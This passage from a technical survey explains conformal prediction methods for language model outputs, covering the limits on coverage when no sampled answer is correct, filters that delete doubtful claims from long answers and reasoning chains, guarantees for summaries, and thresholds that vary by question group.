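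Those participants chose from short labels, which take much less effort to compare than paragraphs. The closest evidence for longer text is *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024), which gave readers one or more AI-written passages that could contradict each other. Inconsistent passages made readers think less of the AI but improved their understanding of the information, most clearly when there were two passages. This result is encouraging for small sets but offers little support for giving someone eight news summaries of which only one counts as right. The coverage guarantee does not limit the number of wrong answers in a set.

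A program could make the choice instead. Wang and colleagues took the most confident answer from each set, which raised accuracy by 0.4 to 5.3 percentage points over the model's usual answer across five models and three question datasets. This gain came entirely from the confidence score and not from the conformal threshold, since every non-empty set contains the most confident of the ten samples. The 90% coverage guarantee does not extend to the chosen answer.

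Sets are most useful when a right answer is easier to recognize than to produce. A person trying to remember a name will often recognize it in a list of three. Shahrokhi and colleagues count a program as admissible if it passes all its tests. A user with those tests can run every program in the set and keep one that passes. They could also just keep sampling until a program passes, in which case the guarantee is mainly useful for deciding how many samples to plan for. A user without tests or relevant knowledge, such as a patient reading several diagnoses, can see from the set that the model is uncertain but gets little help in choosing between the answers.

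## When no sampled answer is correct

A prediction set drawn from samples can contain only answers the model generated, so its coverage can't exceed the share of questions for which at least one sample is correct. If that share is 40%, no threshold can reach a 90% coverage target. Multiple-choice questions don't have this limit, because the correct option is always listed.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* when they extended a multiple-choice benchmark to free text. On the multiple-choice tasks, every model in their main comparison averaged above the 90% coverage target. For free text, they sampled 20 answers to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions and counted exact matches as correct. All seven models fell short of 90%, with coverage ranging from 76.5% for Falcon-7B to 88.9% for Qwen-72B, and stronger models generally came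 closer to the target. Ye and colleagues noted that coverage could no longer be guaranteed, since even a set with all 20 answers might not include a correct one.

Set size was also harder to interpret. Llama-2-13B had smaller sets than Qwen-72B (an average of 2.4 answers against 2.6), but its coverage was 5 percentage points lower.

ConU assumes the problem away, and conformal language modeling returns no thresholds when the target is out of reach.

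### How CAELUM builds a set

Ilia Azizi's *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (November 2026) introduces CAELUM, a method that measures the ceiling and builds it into a guarantee.

1. The model writes five clarified versions of the question. "What is the capital of South Africa?" has three valid answers, depending on the branch of government, so the versions might each name a branch.
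2. The model answers each version ten times, which gives 50 answers.
3. A program groups answers with similar meanings and ranks the groups by size.
4. The program splits the uncertainty into two parts. The average entropy within each version stands for the model's ignorance. The entropy of all 50 answers minus this average stands for ambiguity in the question.
5. Each calibration question gets a score, which is the combined share of the groups ranked above the correct one, or 1 if no group is correct. The program divides this score by a weight, 1 + ambiguity + λ × ignorance.
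6. One set of labeled questions determines the λ that gives the smallest sets on average. A separate set determines the conformal threshold.

For a new question, the program multiplies the threshold by that question's weight to get a limit. It keeps every group for which the groups ranked above it have a combined share no greater than this limit. Suppose the groups have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.3. With a weight of 1, the limit is 0.3 and the set contains only the largest group. With a weight of 2, the limit is 0.6 and the set also contains the second group.

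As an example of step 4, suppose the model always answers Pretoria to two versions of the South Africa question, Cape Town to two others and Bloemfontein to the fifth. The pooled entropy is 1.05 and the entropy within each version is 0, so the method attributes all the uncertainty to ambiguity. If the model answered every version with the three cities in the same 4:4:2 ratio, the pooled entropy would be the same, but the method would attribute all of it to ignorance. The main experiments replaced group entropy with a measure based on degrees of similarity, like the one in kernel language entropy.

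### The ceiling in practice

Azizi tested CAELUM with a 90% target on 2,104 questions from six datasets: TriviaQA, OpenNQ, SimpleQA, PopQA, AmbigQA and AmbigInst. The last two include ambiguous questions or instructions. The main models, Qwen3-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, are small by current standards. Some tests also used Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

In 16 of the 18 main combinations of model and dataset, coverage equaled the share of test questions with a correct sample. Only two combinations reached 90% coverage, both on AmbigInst. Qwen3-8B had 81.1% coverage on TriviaQA, 53.3% on PopQA and 36.7% on SimpleQA. Gemma's sets on SimpleQA contained only 1.7 groups on average, but their coverage was 20.7%, so a user who took their small size as a sign of confidence would usually have been misled.

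For example, when asked which European city has the Museum of Bags and Purses, Qwen3-8B named Antwerp in 72% of its answers and Madrid in the other 28%. The set contained both cities but not the correct answer, Amsterdam.

Coverage follows the ceiling so closely because of the scoring rule. Questions with no correct sample have a score of 1 before weighting. If they make up more than 10% of the calibration set, the threshold for 90% coverage has to be about as high as their scores. At that level, the conformal step excludes almost no groups, so nearly every set contains everything the model sampled. In a check with λ = 0 on all 30 combinations, 97.7% of the sets contained every group.

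### When the weight means something

Azizi warns against using the chosen λ to diagnose why a model is uncertain unless the average set size clearly differs between weights and the chosen λ is stable across different splits of the data. Under that reading, a large λ would suggest that the dataset exposes gaps in the model's knowledge, which would call for looking up facts or abstaining. A λ near 0 would suggest ambiguity, which would call for asking the user what they meant.

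These conditions often failed. Raising λ from 0 to a million changed the size of only 3.7% of the sets. In three of the 18 main combinations, all 4,011 candidate values of λ gave the same average size, and the program chose 0 only because of its tie-breaking rule. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, λ was 47.4 in the main split. In four splits with a randomized version of the score, λ averaged 14.6 with a standard deviation of 23.8, while the average set size stayed close to 1.8 groups.

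The ambiguity measure is also weak, with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.63 for separating questions labeled ambiguous from the others. Including ignorance in the weight didn't make the sets smaller, as they averaged about 2.21 groups with or without it. CAELUM's main contribution is therefore its treatment of the ceiling.

### Questions predicted to be answerable

Before sampling any answers, a classifier can predict from the question alone whether the model will produce a correct one. The system then calibrates the threshold using only questions that the classifier selects. Let α be the error limit and ρ the share of selected questions for which no sample is correct. Coverage among the selected questions satisfies

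1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − ρ

If the error limit is 10% and 15% of the selected questions are false predictions, meaning that they have no correct sample, coverage is between 75% and 85%. It cannot exceed 85% because the false predictions cannot be covered. At least 90% of the selected questions have scores within the threshold, and up to 15% of the selected questions could be false predictions that also fall within it, which leaves at least 75% covered. Coverage will usually be near 85%, because questions with no correct sample tend to have the highest scores, so most of the questions above the threshold could not have been covered anyway.

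The lower bound holds on average over calibration sets and over the questions the classifier selects. It does not cover the other questions, so if the classifier selects 60% of questions in this example, the bound for all questions together is 60% × 75%, or 45%.

A user who wants at least 90% coverage in the selected group needs α + ρ to be at most 10%, for example 5% each. The classifiers in Azizi's tests were not accurate enough for this. The table shows an audit of three cutoffs, averaged over combinations and splits. The last column applies the bound to the average ρ with a 10% error limit.

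| Cutoff for predicting "answerable" | Questions selected | ρ | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96.6% | 32.9% | 57–67% |
| 0.5 | 57.8% | 26.5% | 64–74% |
| 0.7 | 19.2% | 16.1% | 74–84% |

The strictest cutoff excludes four questions in five, and 90% coverage is still impossible among the rest.

In the main test of this approach, mean coverage was 0.74 among the selected questions and 0.65 among all questions. These averages come from 78 of 120 evaluations (30 combinations with four splits each). Azizi excluded evaluations in which the training or calibration labels were all the same or the classifier's AUROC on the calibration questions was below 0.55. Because this filter used calibration labels, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the remaining 78.

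The two averages are also over different groups of questions. Coverage was higher in the selected group because the classifier had removed some questions the model was likely to fail, not because the model's answers had improved.

### Three other responses to the ceiling

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate the lowest error limit that sampling allows and guarantee coverage only above it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, accept that sampling will sometimes fail and bound these failures separately. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, add to the prediction set a label that stands for every answer the model hasn't produced.

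Suppose a model samples no correct answer for 15% of questions, the user asks for a 10% error limit, and the calibration set is large. The methods would then do the following.

| Method | Result | What the guarantee applies to |
|---|---|---|
| CAELUM | 75–85% coverage, if ρ is also 15% | Questions predicted to be answerable |
| Feasibility-aware calibration | Reports that the lowest possible limit is about 15% | All questions, but only for limits that can be met |
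| MiRD | Limits the overall error rate to about 25% | All questions, with the 10% limit applying only where a correct answer was sampled |
| Missing mass | 90% coverage, with the extra label in at least 5% of sets | All questions, counting a set with the label as covered |

### Feasibility-aware calibration

When F of n calibration questions have no correct sample, Li and colleagues put the lowest achievable error limit at F/(n + 1). However, they choose a threshold by conformal risk control, which requires a limit of at least (F + 1)/(n + 1). If 12 of 99 calibration questions have no correct sample, the two limits are 12% and 13%.

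For an error limit α that can be met, the stated guarantee is that the set contains a correct answer with probability at least 1 − α, on average over all questions. This needs qualifying because the method uses the same calibration set to judge whether a limit can be met. Suppose the true sampling failure rate is 12% and the user wants a 10% error limit. In about 24% of calibration sets with 99 questions, sampling will by chance fail on nine or fewer. The method then accepts the limit even though coverage can't exceed 88%. The average guarantee still holds if calibration sets that lead the method to reject the limit count as having no errors, but it doesn't hold for only those where the method accepts the limit.

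A larger calibration set makes such mistakes less common for limits well below the true floor. Li and colleagues used about 2,000 questions in their main tests, which covered six datasets and five models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over 100 splits, coverage typically fell short of the target when the target was above the estimated ceiling, and was close to or above the target otherwise. All reasonable confidence scores gave similar coverage, but better ones produced smaller sets.

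### Two kinds of failure in MiRD

A set can fail because the model never sampled a correct answer or because the threshold excluded one that it did sample. Hu and colleagues write the overall error rate as

P(miss) = P(never sampled) + P(excluded | sampled) × P(sampled)

If 15% of questions have no correct sample and the threshold excludes the correct answers for 10% of the remaining 85%, the overall error rate is 15% + 8.5%, or 23.5%. The paper's main bound adds the two rates, which gives 25%.

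The sampling failure rate is estimated as (F + 1)/(n + 1). On average over calibration sets, this estimate is at least the true rate, but the estimate from a single calibration set can be too low. The user chooses the limit on wrongly excluded answers, and the limit on the overall error rate then depends on how often sampling fails.

MiRD sets the threshold using every calibration question, including those with no correct sample. An answer's uncertainty is one minus the share of samples with the same meaning, so a reference answer that matches no sample has an uncertainty of 1.

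The proof assumes that these calibration scores are exchangeable with the score of a new question for which sampling succeeded. This can't be strictly true, since a sampled answer always has an uncertainty below 1. Hu and colleagues give a second argument that avoids most of this difficulty. Including the failed questions can only raise the threshold, so the set contains everything it would have contained with calibration on successful questions alone.

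This makes the sets larger than necessary. If sampling fails for more than 10% of calibration questions and the exclusion limit is 10%, the threshold is 1 and the set contains every sample, including any correct ones. The true error rate in the example is then 15%, below the 25% bound. In tests with eight models, from Qwen2.5-3B to LLaMA-3.1-70B, the average error rate on TriviaQA stayed below the bound at every limit tried.

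### Missing mass and the decision to sample again

The missing mass is the probability that a new sample will have a meaning that has not yet appeared. Noorani and colleagues estimate it with the Good–Turing formula, N₁/t, where N₁ is the number of meanings that have appeared exactly once in t samples. They also derive an estimate of how much one more sample would reduce it, 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of meanings that have appeared exactly twice.

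Suppose ten samples have five different meanings, which appear four, two, two, one and one times. The estimated missing mass is 2/10, or 20%, and another sample should reduce it by about 4 percentage points. The system keeps sampling while the expected reduction is above a cutoff, chosen so that the average number of samples stays within a budget. (The algorithm printed in the paper reverses this inequality, but the theorem and the explanation make the intention clear.)

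The estimate can fail when there are few samples. If the first three answers are all different, N₂ is 0 and the formula predicts no gain from a fourth answer, even though the estimated missing mass is 100%. Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that both quantities are hard to estimate from very few samples.

The label "Everything Else" stands for all unseen answers. Its conformal score is 2 minus the estimated missing mass, while a sampled answer's score is 1 minus its estimated probability. A set therefore includes the label only after it includes every sampled answer, and as the score threshold rises, the label is added first for questions with a high missing mass. Under exchangeability, the set contains the correct answer or the label with probability at least 1 − α, for any target and any model. This guarantee is an average over all questions, and it holds even if the missing mass estimate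 is inaccurate. A system that put the label in every set would also satisfy it, so the method is useful only if few sets contain the label.

In their tests, the label appeared much less often with the new method than with two earlier methods to which they had added it. On 300 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, with Mixtral-8x7B and a 95% target, it appeared in 16% of the new method's sets, compared with 70% for conformal language modeling and 61% for the variant that calibrates one filter at a time. The differences were smaller on questions about dates with a 70% target, where the rates were 25% for the new method, 32% for conformal language modeling and 51% for the variant. Neither earlier method was designed to use the label, so the comparison favors the new one.

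Like semantic entropy, the missing mass can't reveal an error that the model repeats in every sample. Azizi found that, with 50 samples per question, the Good–Turing estimate detected when no sampled answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.55. A classifier trained on uncertainty scores, group sizes and features of the question reached 0.78, but its training data could include other models' answers to the same questions, which gave it an advantage. When models from the same family were excluded from the training data, the AUROC was 0.75.

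The better a system detects these failures, the less often it needs the label. If 65% of questions have a correct sample and the target is 90%, a perfect detector would add the label to 25% of sets, while adding it at random would require about 71%. In Azizi's comparison, the trained classifier added the label to 46% of sets and the missing-mass calibration added it to 85%, which was more than the 90% target required. The comparison used a fixed number of samples, so it didn't test the rule for when to sample again.

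### What can raise the ceiling

Sampling more answers brings diminishing returns. When Azizi increased the number of answers per question from 5 to 50, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose by 3 to 14 percentage points in the 26 combinations that started below 90%. Most of that gain came from the first additional samples. On PopQA, no model produced a correct answer for more than 57.2% of questions, even with 50 samples. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern.

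Larger models helped somewhat more on some datasets. With 50 samples per question, Qwen3-8B produced at least one correct answer for 61.1% of all questions, and Qwen3-32B did so for 66.0%. On SimpleQA, the share rose only from 35.0% to 36.6%. These results are consistent with the models lacking knowledge that repeated sampling can't supply, though Azizi notes that they don't prove it. Much stronger models would presumably produce a correct answer for more of the same questions.

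The choice of correctness rule can affect the measured ceiling more than either change. Hu and colleagues tested LLaMA-3.1-8B on TriviaQA with several rules, and the table shows how often no sampled answer was correct under each rule.

| An answer is correct if | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Its similarity to the reference is at least 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Its similarity is at least 0.6 | 4.9% | 2.4% |
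| Its similarity is at least 0.7 | 13.5% | 7.6% |
| It and the reference entail each other | 17.8% | 10.7% |

With 20 samples, a 5% error limit looks easy to meet under the first rule and impossible under the last.

Azizi's rule is lenient and may have accepted some wrong answers. A language model reviewed 4,118 questions for which the rule had found no correct answer, and found one for 168. A second model agreed on only 73. Neither model checked the answers that the rule had accepted. In another test, a different program for comparing meanings merged almost all the answers, so every PopQA question appeared to have a correct sample. Reported coverage on the same answers, with one group per set, rose from 53% to 100%.

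## Removing doubtful claims from a long answer

A biography from a language model may contain ten true statements and two false ones. Abstaining discards the ten true ones too, and a prediction set makes the reader compare several whole biographies. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed deleting the doubtful statements instead. Their method, conformal factuality, limits how often the remaining text contains anything false. Quach and colleagues select sentences with a similar aim, but they draw on several sampled texts instead of editing a single answer.

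### Vague answers as large sets

Mohri and Hashimoto illustrate the idea with the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born. The correct answer is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. Suppose a model answers "Louisville, Kentucky", which is wrong. "Kentucky" would have been correct, and so would "the United States", though it is even less specific.

Each answer y defines a set, which consists of all the statements that entail it:

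E(y) = {y′ : y′ entails y}

Making an answer vaguer enlarges its set. The set for "Louisville, Kentucky" contains every more specific location in Louisville, but not the farm, which is in the larger set for "Kentucky" along with every other location in the state. An answer is correct exactly when the truth entails it, which means that its set contains the truth. The probability that the answer is correct is the coverage of its set, which conformal prediction can control.

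The reader sees one answer, which represents the set of all statements that entail it, and nobody has to list that set. The set can contain a truth that the model never wrote, so coverage isn't capped as it is for sets of sampled answers. If the answer makes no claims, every statement entails it, so the set contains everything.

### Finding the threshold

In practice the method makes an answer less specific by deleting whole claims.

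1. Split each answer into claims.
2. Give every claim a confidence score.
3. Have a person label the claims in n calibration answers as true or false. For each answer, find the lowest threshold above which every claim is true. This is the score of its highest-scoring false claim.
4. Sort these n thresholds and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
5. In a new answer, delete the claims that score below q and merge the rest into fluent text.

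Suppose a calibration answer says that Lincoln was the 16th president (score 0.95), led the Union in the Civil War (0.90), was born in Idaho (0.60) and practiced law (0.50). Its threshold is 0.60, the score of its only false claim. Keeping only claims that score higher removes the false birthplace, but also the true claim that he practiced law. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible threshold, because it needs no deletions.

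With 25 calibration answers and an error limit of 20%, (25 + 1) × 0.8 is 20.8, which rounds up to 21, so q is the 21st smallest of the 25 thresholds.

The proof is the usual rank argument. The new answer also has a threshold, which we could find by labeling its claims. If the 26 answers are exchangeable and there are no ties, this threshold is below q with probability 21/26, or 80.8%. When it is below q, every claim that scores above q is true; otherwise, at least one false claim survives. The proof works for any scoring rule, but a poor rule makes the method delete more true claims.

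Step 5 also assumes that the merged text is true exactly when all the kept claims are true. This assumption saves a lot of labeling, because a person judges each claim once instead of judging every possible shortened answer. However, the model that merges the claims could introduce an error. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list of claims beside the merged text so users can check the text.

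They also describe a variant that tolerates some false claims, for example up to 30% of those kept in a biography. It removed fewer claims, but they found the gains small.

### Results with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024 to write the answers, split them into claims and merge the claims that remained. They took 50 inputs each from FActScore, which asks for short biographies, Natural Questions, and MATH, where the steps of a solution served as claims. They labeled the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in crowdworkers' labels from earlier studies. Claims labeled factual or subjective counted as true, and those labeled unverifiable or false counted as false.

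They compared five scoring rules. Two were baselines, one that scored claims at random and one that gave earlier claims higher scores. A third asked GPT-4 how confident it was in each claim. A fourth, frequency scoring, had GPT-4 write five more answers and check how many of them supported the claim. The fifth used the human labels to show the best possible result. Frequency scoring did best among the rules usable in practice.

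| Questions | GPT-4 answers with no false claims | After filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25–30% | about 80% | about half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | about a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | about 90% | about 10% |

The paper's starting point for FActScore is 30% in the introduction but about 25% in the results section. The introduction also reports 95% for MATH, at a stricter setting that still kept most of the claims.

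GPT-4's starting point on biographies is low partly because one false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. If a biography has 20 claims and each is independently true with probability 0.95, it has no false claims only 36% of the time.

To test the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto randomly split each set of 50 answers in half 1,000 times, using one half as a calibration set to choose the threshold and the other to measure the result. On average, the share of answers with no false claims closely matched the target, with a standard deviation across splits of about 9 percentage points. Part of this variation is noise from testing on only 25 answers, but the true rate also varies because the threshold is chosen from only 25 answers. At a 20% error limit, the true rate has a standard deviation of 7.6 points, and about 9% of calibration sets would give a threshold that leaves fewer than 70%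 of answers free of false claims.

The share of claims removed also depends on how finely the program splits an answer. GPT-4's answer about a basketball draft became "Donovan Mitchell, who is a person, was picked 13th overall", so the program apparently extracted a claim that Mitchell is a person. The filter easily keeps trivial claims like this, which makes it look less destructive than it is.

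### Empty answers

GPT-4 wrote several sentences about the Colombian high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera. Filtering left only the statements that the model was uncertain and that a search engine would be more reliable. The filtered answer counted as a success because it contained no false claims.

Conformal factuality therefore limits the error rate across all answers, including empty ones, which take the place of refusals. If 20% of filtered answers contain a false claim and 30% are empty, 29% of the non-empty answers contain a false claim.

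With GPT-4 and a 20% limit, most biographies lost about half of their claims, so the method did not work mainly by emptying answers. Empty answers become a bigger problem at stricter limits. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the filter on answers from models that had a reference text to consult. They used biographies, mathematics problems and Natural Questions, and GPT-5 nano labeled the claims. At high targets, the filter removed so much that the output was often empty or of little use.

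They recommend reporting the share of answers that are not empty and the error rate among those answers. A third measure is whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to work out the answer to the question. A long and entirely true answer can still fail this test.

When Chen and colleagues replaced a quarter of the true claims in both the calibration and test answers with plausible falsehoods, the filter could still reach its target, but it returned many more empty answers. The scores couldn't separate the falsehoods from true claims, so the threshold had to rise.

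Larger Llama models scored claims better than smaller ones, but larger Qwen3 models scored them worse. An entailment model with only 184 million parameters, which checks whether the reference text supports a claim, matched or outperformed the language models on biographies. The paper reports that gpt-oss-20b needs over 100 times as much computation as this model. The paper's estimates imply a factor of about 29 for a single response, although language-model scores that average five responses would need five times as much computation.

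Methods also differ in which claims they count as correct. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the filter to questions that require information from several documents. It accepts only claims that a verifier labels as supported, so a true but irrelevant claim counts as an error, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto's rule would accept it.

### What deletion leaves behind

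Removing claims can make an answer misleading even if every remaining claim is true. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and added that it was unclear which one the user meant. The filtered answer described only Sleepy John Estes, the blues musician, so a user who wanted the football player would no longer see that the name was ambiguous.

Deletion can also remove something a later sentence refers to. The filtered biography of Sharad Kumar, an Indian high jumper, says he pursued his passion for sports "despite his condition", but the filter removed the sentence about his polio.

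*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites doubtful claims in vaguer terms instead of deleting them. An uncertain birth date might become "in the 1940s". This is closer to the Lincoln example than deletion is, because it keeps the part of the claim that the model is likely to have right. On SimpleQA and Natural Questions, it made answers more accurate but less detailed. The paper also describes training a model to adjust its level of detail this way without a separate rewriting step.

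Vaguer wording helps less in mathematics. One MATH problem asks for the sum of all integers that satisfy |x| + 1 > 7 and |x + 1| ≤ 7. The integers are −8 and −7, so the answer is −15. GPT-4 simplified both inequalities correctly, then said that the solutions were −7 and 7 and that their sum was 0. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter deleted the false statement about the solutions but kept "The sum of the integers -7 and 7 is 0." That statement is true, but it still gives the reader the wrong answer to the problem.

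### Claims that depend on one another

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard for reasoning. An output is coherently factual if each claim follows from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. A true claim fails this standard if the output omits a step it needs.

To apply the standard, they represent each solution as a dependency graph, where each claim is a point and an arrow runs from one claim to another that relies on it. A claim's ancestors are all the claims it relies on, directly or through other claims.

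1. GPT-4o reads the claims and draws the graph.
2. Each claim gets a risk score, which is high if few of five alternative solutions contain it.
3. For each possible threshold, the program keeps the claims whose risk is no higher than the threshold, then deletes any that have lost an ancestor. This gives a series of partial solutions, each containing the one before.
4. For each calibration solution, the program finds the risk level at which a partial solution first fails to be coherently factual.
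5. The conformal quantile of these levels sets the threshold for new solutions.

Claims that look safe on their own can now be removed because they depend on a risky one. To account for this, a second version of the score averages a claim's own risk with the median risk of the claims that depend on it.

The guarantee has the same form as before. With probability at least 1 − α, the filtered solution is coherently factual. This holds even if GPT-4o draws bad graphs, provided that people judge the partial solutions directly. Judging them takes a lot of work because a solution can have many partial versions. Labeling each claim once, assuming that its ancestors are true, takes less work, but the result then depends on the graph being right.

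In one problem, an investment grows from $1,000 to $1,225 in three years, and the task is to find the annual interest rate. Ordinary claim filtering deleted the compound interest formula but kept several lines explaining what the letters "in the formula" mean. The coherent filter kept the formula and every later step, including the correct answer of 7%.

Requiring coherence can also remove a correct answer. In a problem about the domain of a function, the ordinary filter kept the correct result, 11/2, without the inequality that leads to it, while the coherent filter kept the inequality but left out the result.

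Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested the method on the 50 MATH answers from GPT-4 that Mohri and Hashimoto used. About 90% of the filtered solutions were coherently factual when the method kept close to 80% of the claims, and 85% when it kept nearly 90% of them. The ordinary filter missed its targets when judged by this stricter standard. Applying the ordinary filter and then deleting claims with missing ancestors gave coherent solutions, but removed more claims than the user's limit required.

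The coherent solutions were as complete as the others. At a 10% limit, 64% of the error-free solutions contained the right final answer with either filter. The coherent solutions were also easier to check. On problems where the two filters gave different results, GPT-4o misjudged whether a filtered solution contained an error for 19% of the coherent solutions and 37% of the others.

The filtered solutions can also serve as a starting point for a new attempt. The researchers gave GPT the question and a filtered solution and asked it to fill in the rest. Without the filtered solution, GPT made errors on 28% of the questions.

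| Error limit for the filter | Errors after coherent filtering | Errors after ordinary filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| 15% | 14% | 18.8% |

The definition of coherent factuality alone does not rule out the misleading sum in the integer problem, because anyone can deduce that −7 and 7 add up to 0. GPT-4o's graphs usually connect a claim to whatever the model derived it from, even if the derivation was wrong, so deleting the false solutions also deletes their sum. In a comparison on ten problems, graphs with these extra arrows gave better results than ideal graphs that people drew by hand.

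How well the approach works depends on the model that draws the graphs and on the kind of text. All ten GPT-4o graphs that the researchers checked were valid, compared with four of ten from Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-4o had trouble with long solutions with many claims. On biographies, its graphs were nonsensical and contained loops, which is unsurprising because the facts in a biography rarely follow from one another.

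### Keeping the beginning of a solution

If every step relies only on earlier steps, cutting off the end of a solution never removes the premises of the steps that remain. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, use this to avoid needing a graph. Their method, CROP, keeps the longest opening part of a solution in which no step's risk score exceeds a threshold λ.

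Raising λ never shortens this opening part, or prefix, so an error in it stays there. Conformal risk control can therefore set λ, as it set Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' threshold for abstaining. CROP chooses the highest λ that passes the same test, with calibration prefixes that contain an error counted in place of wrong answers.

A new prefix then contains an error with probability at most α, on average over calibration sets. What counts as an error depends on the step labels, and in the main tests other language models produced many of those labels.

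In one example, James has 90 Pokémon cards, 40 of them water cards. He loses eight water cards and buys 14 grass cards, and the task is to find the percentage that are now water cards. The model correctly calculated that 32 water cards remained, then gave the new total as 104 because it did not subtract the eight lost cards. That step had a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP kept only the two steps before it. A second model continued from there, found the correct total of 96 and answered 33%.

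CROP also discards correct steps after the cut. In this example, the model repeated the correct number of water cards after its mistake, and a dependency graph might have kept that step.

The main tests used 2,819 solutions to arithmetic expressions and to school word problems from GSM8K. The risk scores came mainly from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model trained to judge individual steps. At a 5% limit, CROP kept 97.2% of the steps in the arithmetic solutions, compared with 95.8% for a method that accepted or rejected whole solutions. On GSM8K, CROP kept 81.6% and the other method kept 77.9%, with overlapping margins of error. Only 402 of the solutions contained an error, so there was little room for improvement.

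A score that ranks steps well doesn't necessarily give the longest prefixes, because one correct step with a high risk score near the start is enough to cut off the rest of the solution. At the 5% limit, CROP returned an empty prefix for 6.4% of the GSM8K solutions and for none of the arithmetic ones.

Cheung and colleagues also gave the prefixes to four models and asked them to finish the solutions. For comparison, they gave the models only the question, the full original solution, or a solution that had passed the all-or-nothing test. With CROP's prefixes, the models' accuracy was about 1 to 5.5 percentage points higher than with the best alternative in five of eight combinations of model and question set, and about 1 point lower in the other three.

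On problems that the original solution had got wrong, a prefix that stopped at or before the first error raised accuracy by almost 6 points compared with giving the model only the question. A prefix that included the error lowered accuracy by 20 points. The limit on errors is therefore useful for a system that continues from the prefix, although it does not guarantee that the model will finish the problem correctly.

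### Summaries that keep what matters

Claim filters limit false statements but not the loss of true ones. In a summary of a medical record, leaving out an important fact may be the greater danger. The method in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) limits omissions instead. It selects sentences from a document so that, with probability at least 1 − α, the selection contains at least a share β of the important ones.

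A model scores each sentence for importance. Labels mark the important sentences in each calibration document, and the program finds the highest score threshold that still keeps the required share, β, of them. If β is 100%, this threshold is the score of the lowest-scoring important sentence. The program then sorts the thresholds from all n calibration documents and uses the k-th smallest, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down and α is the error limit. With n = 100 and α = 20%, it uses the 20th smallest. The new document's own threshold is at least this high with probability 1 − 20/101, or 80.2%.

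Returning the whole document always satisfies this guarantee, so the useful measure is how many sentences the method can remove. The table shows the results when at least 80% of summaries had to contain at least 80% of the important sentences, using importance scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

| Documents | Important sentences | Sentences removed |
|---|---|---|
| Company earnings calls | 10% | 37% |
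| Chinese customer service conversations | 27% | 49% |
| News articles | 10% | 26% |
| Abstracts, introductions and conclusions of scientific papers | 6% | 41% |
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 81% | 14% |

The method met its coverage targets on average over 400 random splits of the data, but the summaries were long. Only a tenth of the sentences in an earnings call were important, yet the method had to keep 63% of all sentences. When it used scores from older techniques that compare sentences with one another, it usually removed even fewer. Only the first two collections came with sentence labels. For the others, a program or a language model labeled the important sentences, so the guarantee applies to those labels.

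Different users can also get different summaries of the same document. For example, a doctor and a hospital administrator can each label the calibration documents according to their needs, and each gets a separate threshold.

Selected sentences often read awkwardly together, so Kuwahara and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to rewrite them while keeping all the information. They compared this with asking it to summarize the earnings calls directly. Only 55% to 70% of the direct summaries kept the requested share of important information. The rewritten summaries were about as short and kept that share much more often, though less often than the selected sentences did before rewriting. The guarantee does not cover the rewritten text.

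## Particular kinds of question and changed conditions

Suppose a system answers 900 common questions with an error rate of 2% and 100 rare ones with an error rate of 40%. It makes 18 + 40 = 58 errors, or 5.8% overall, which meets a 6% limit. Someone who asks only rare questions still gets a wrong answer 40% of the time. A marginal guarantee allows this and also assumes the mix of questions stays the same. If half the questions were rare, the overall error rate would rise to 21%.

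### Separate thresholds for each group

The simplest remedy is to give each kind of question its own calibration set and threshold. The usual proofs then apply within each group, but each group has fewer labeled questions. Splitting 1,000 calibration questions into 20 equal groups leaves 50 in each. With a 10% error limit, the true coverage of a conformal set calibrated on 50 questions has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a set calibrated on all 1,000. With the same limit and only five calibration questions in a group, a claim filter would have to delete every claim.

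Limiting selective risk takes even more data. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 10%, a single group needs at least 29 answers without an error, and each of 20 groups needs at least 57 if the limits must all hold at once.

Groups can also overlap. The subject of one biography may be a woman, a scientist and little known, and setting a separate threshold for every combination would make the groups even smaller.

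### A threshold that varies with the question

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) fit one formula to all the calibration data instead of splitting it. They use it to filter claims. Each calibration answer has a threshold, which is the score of its highest-scoring false claim. The ordinary filter uses one high quantile of these thresholds for every new answer, while theirs lets the quantile depend on features of the question and answer, such as the topic or the length.

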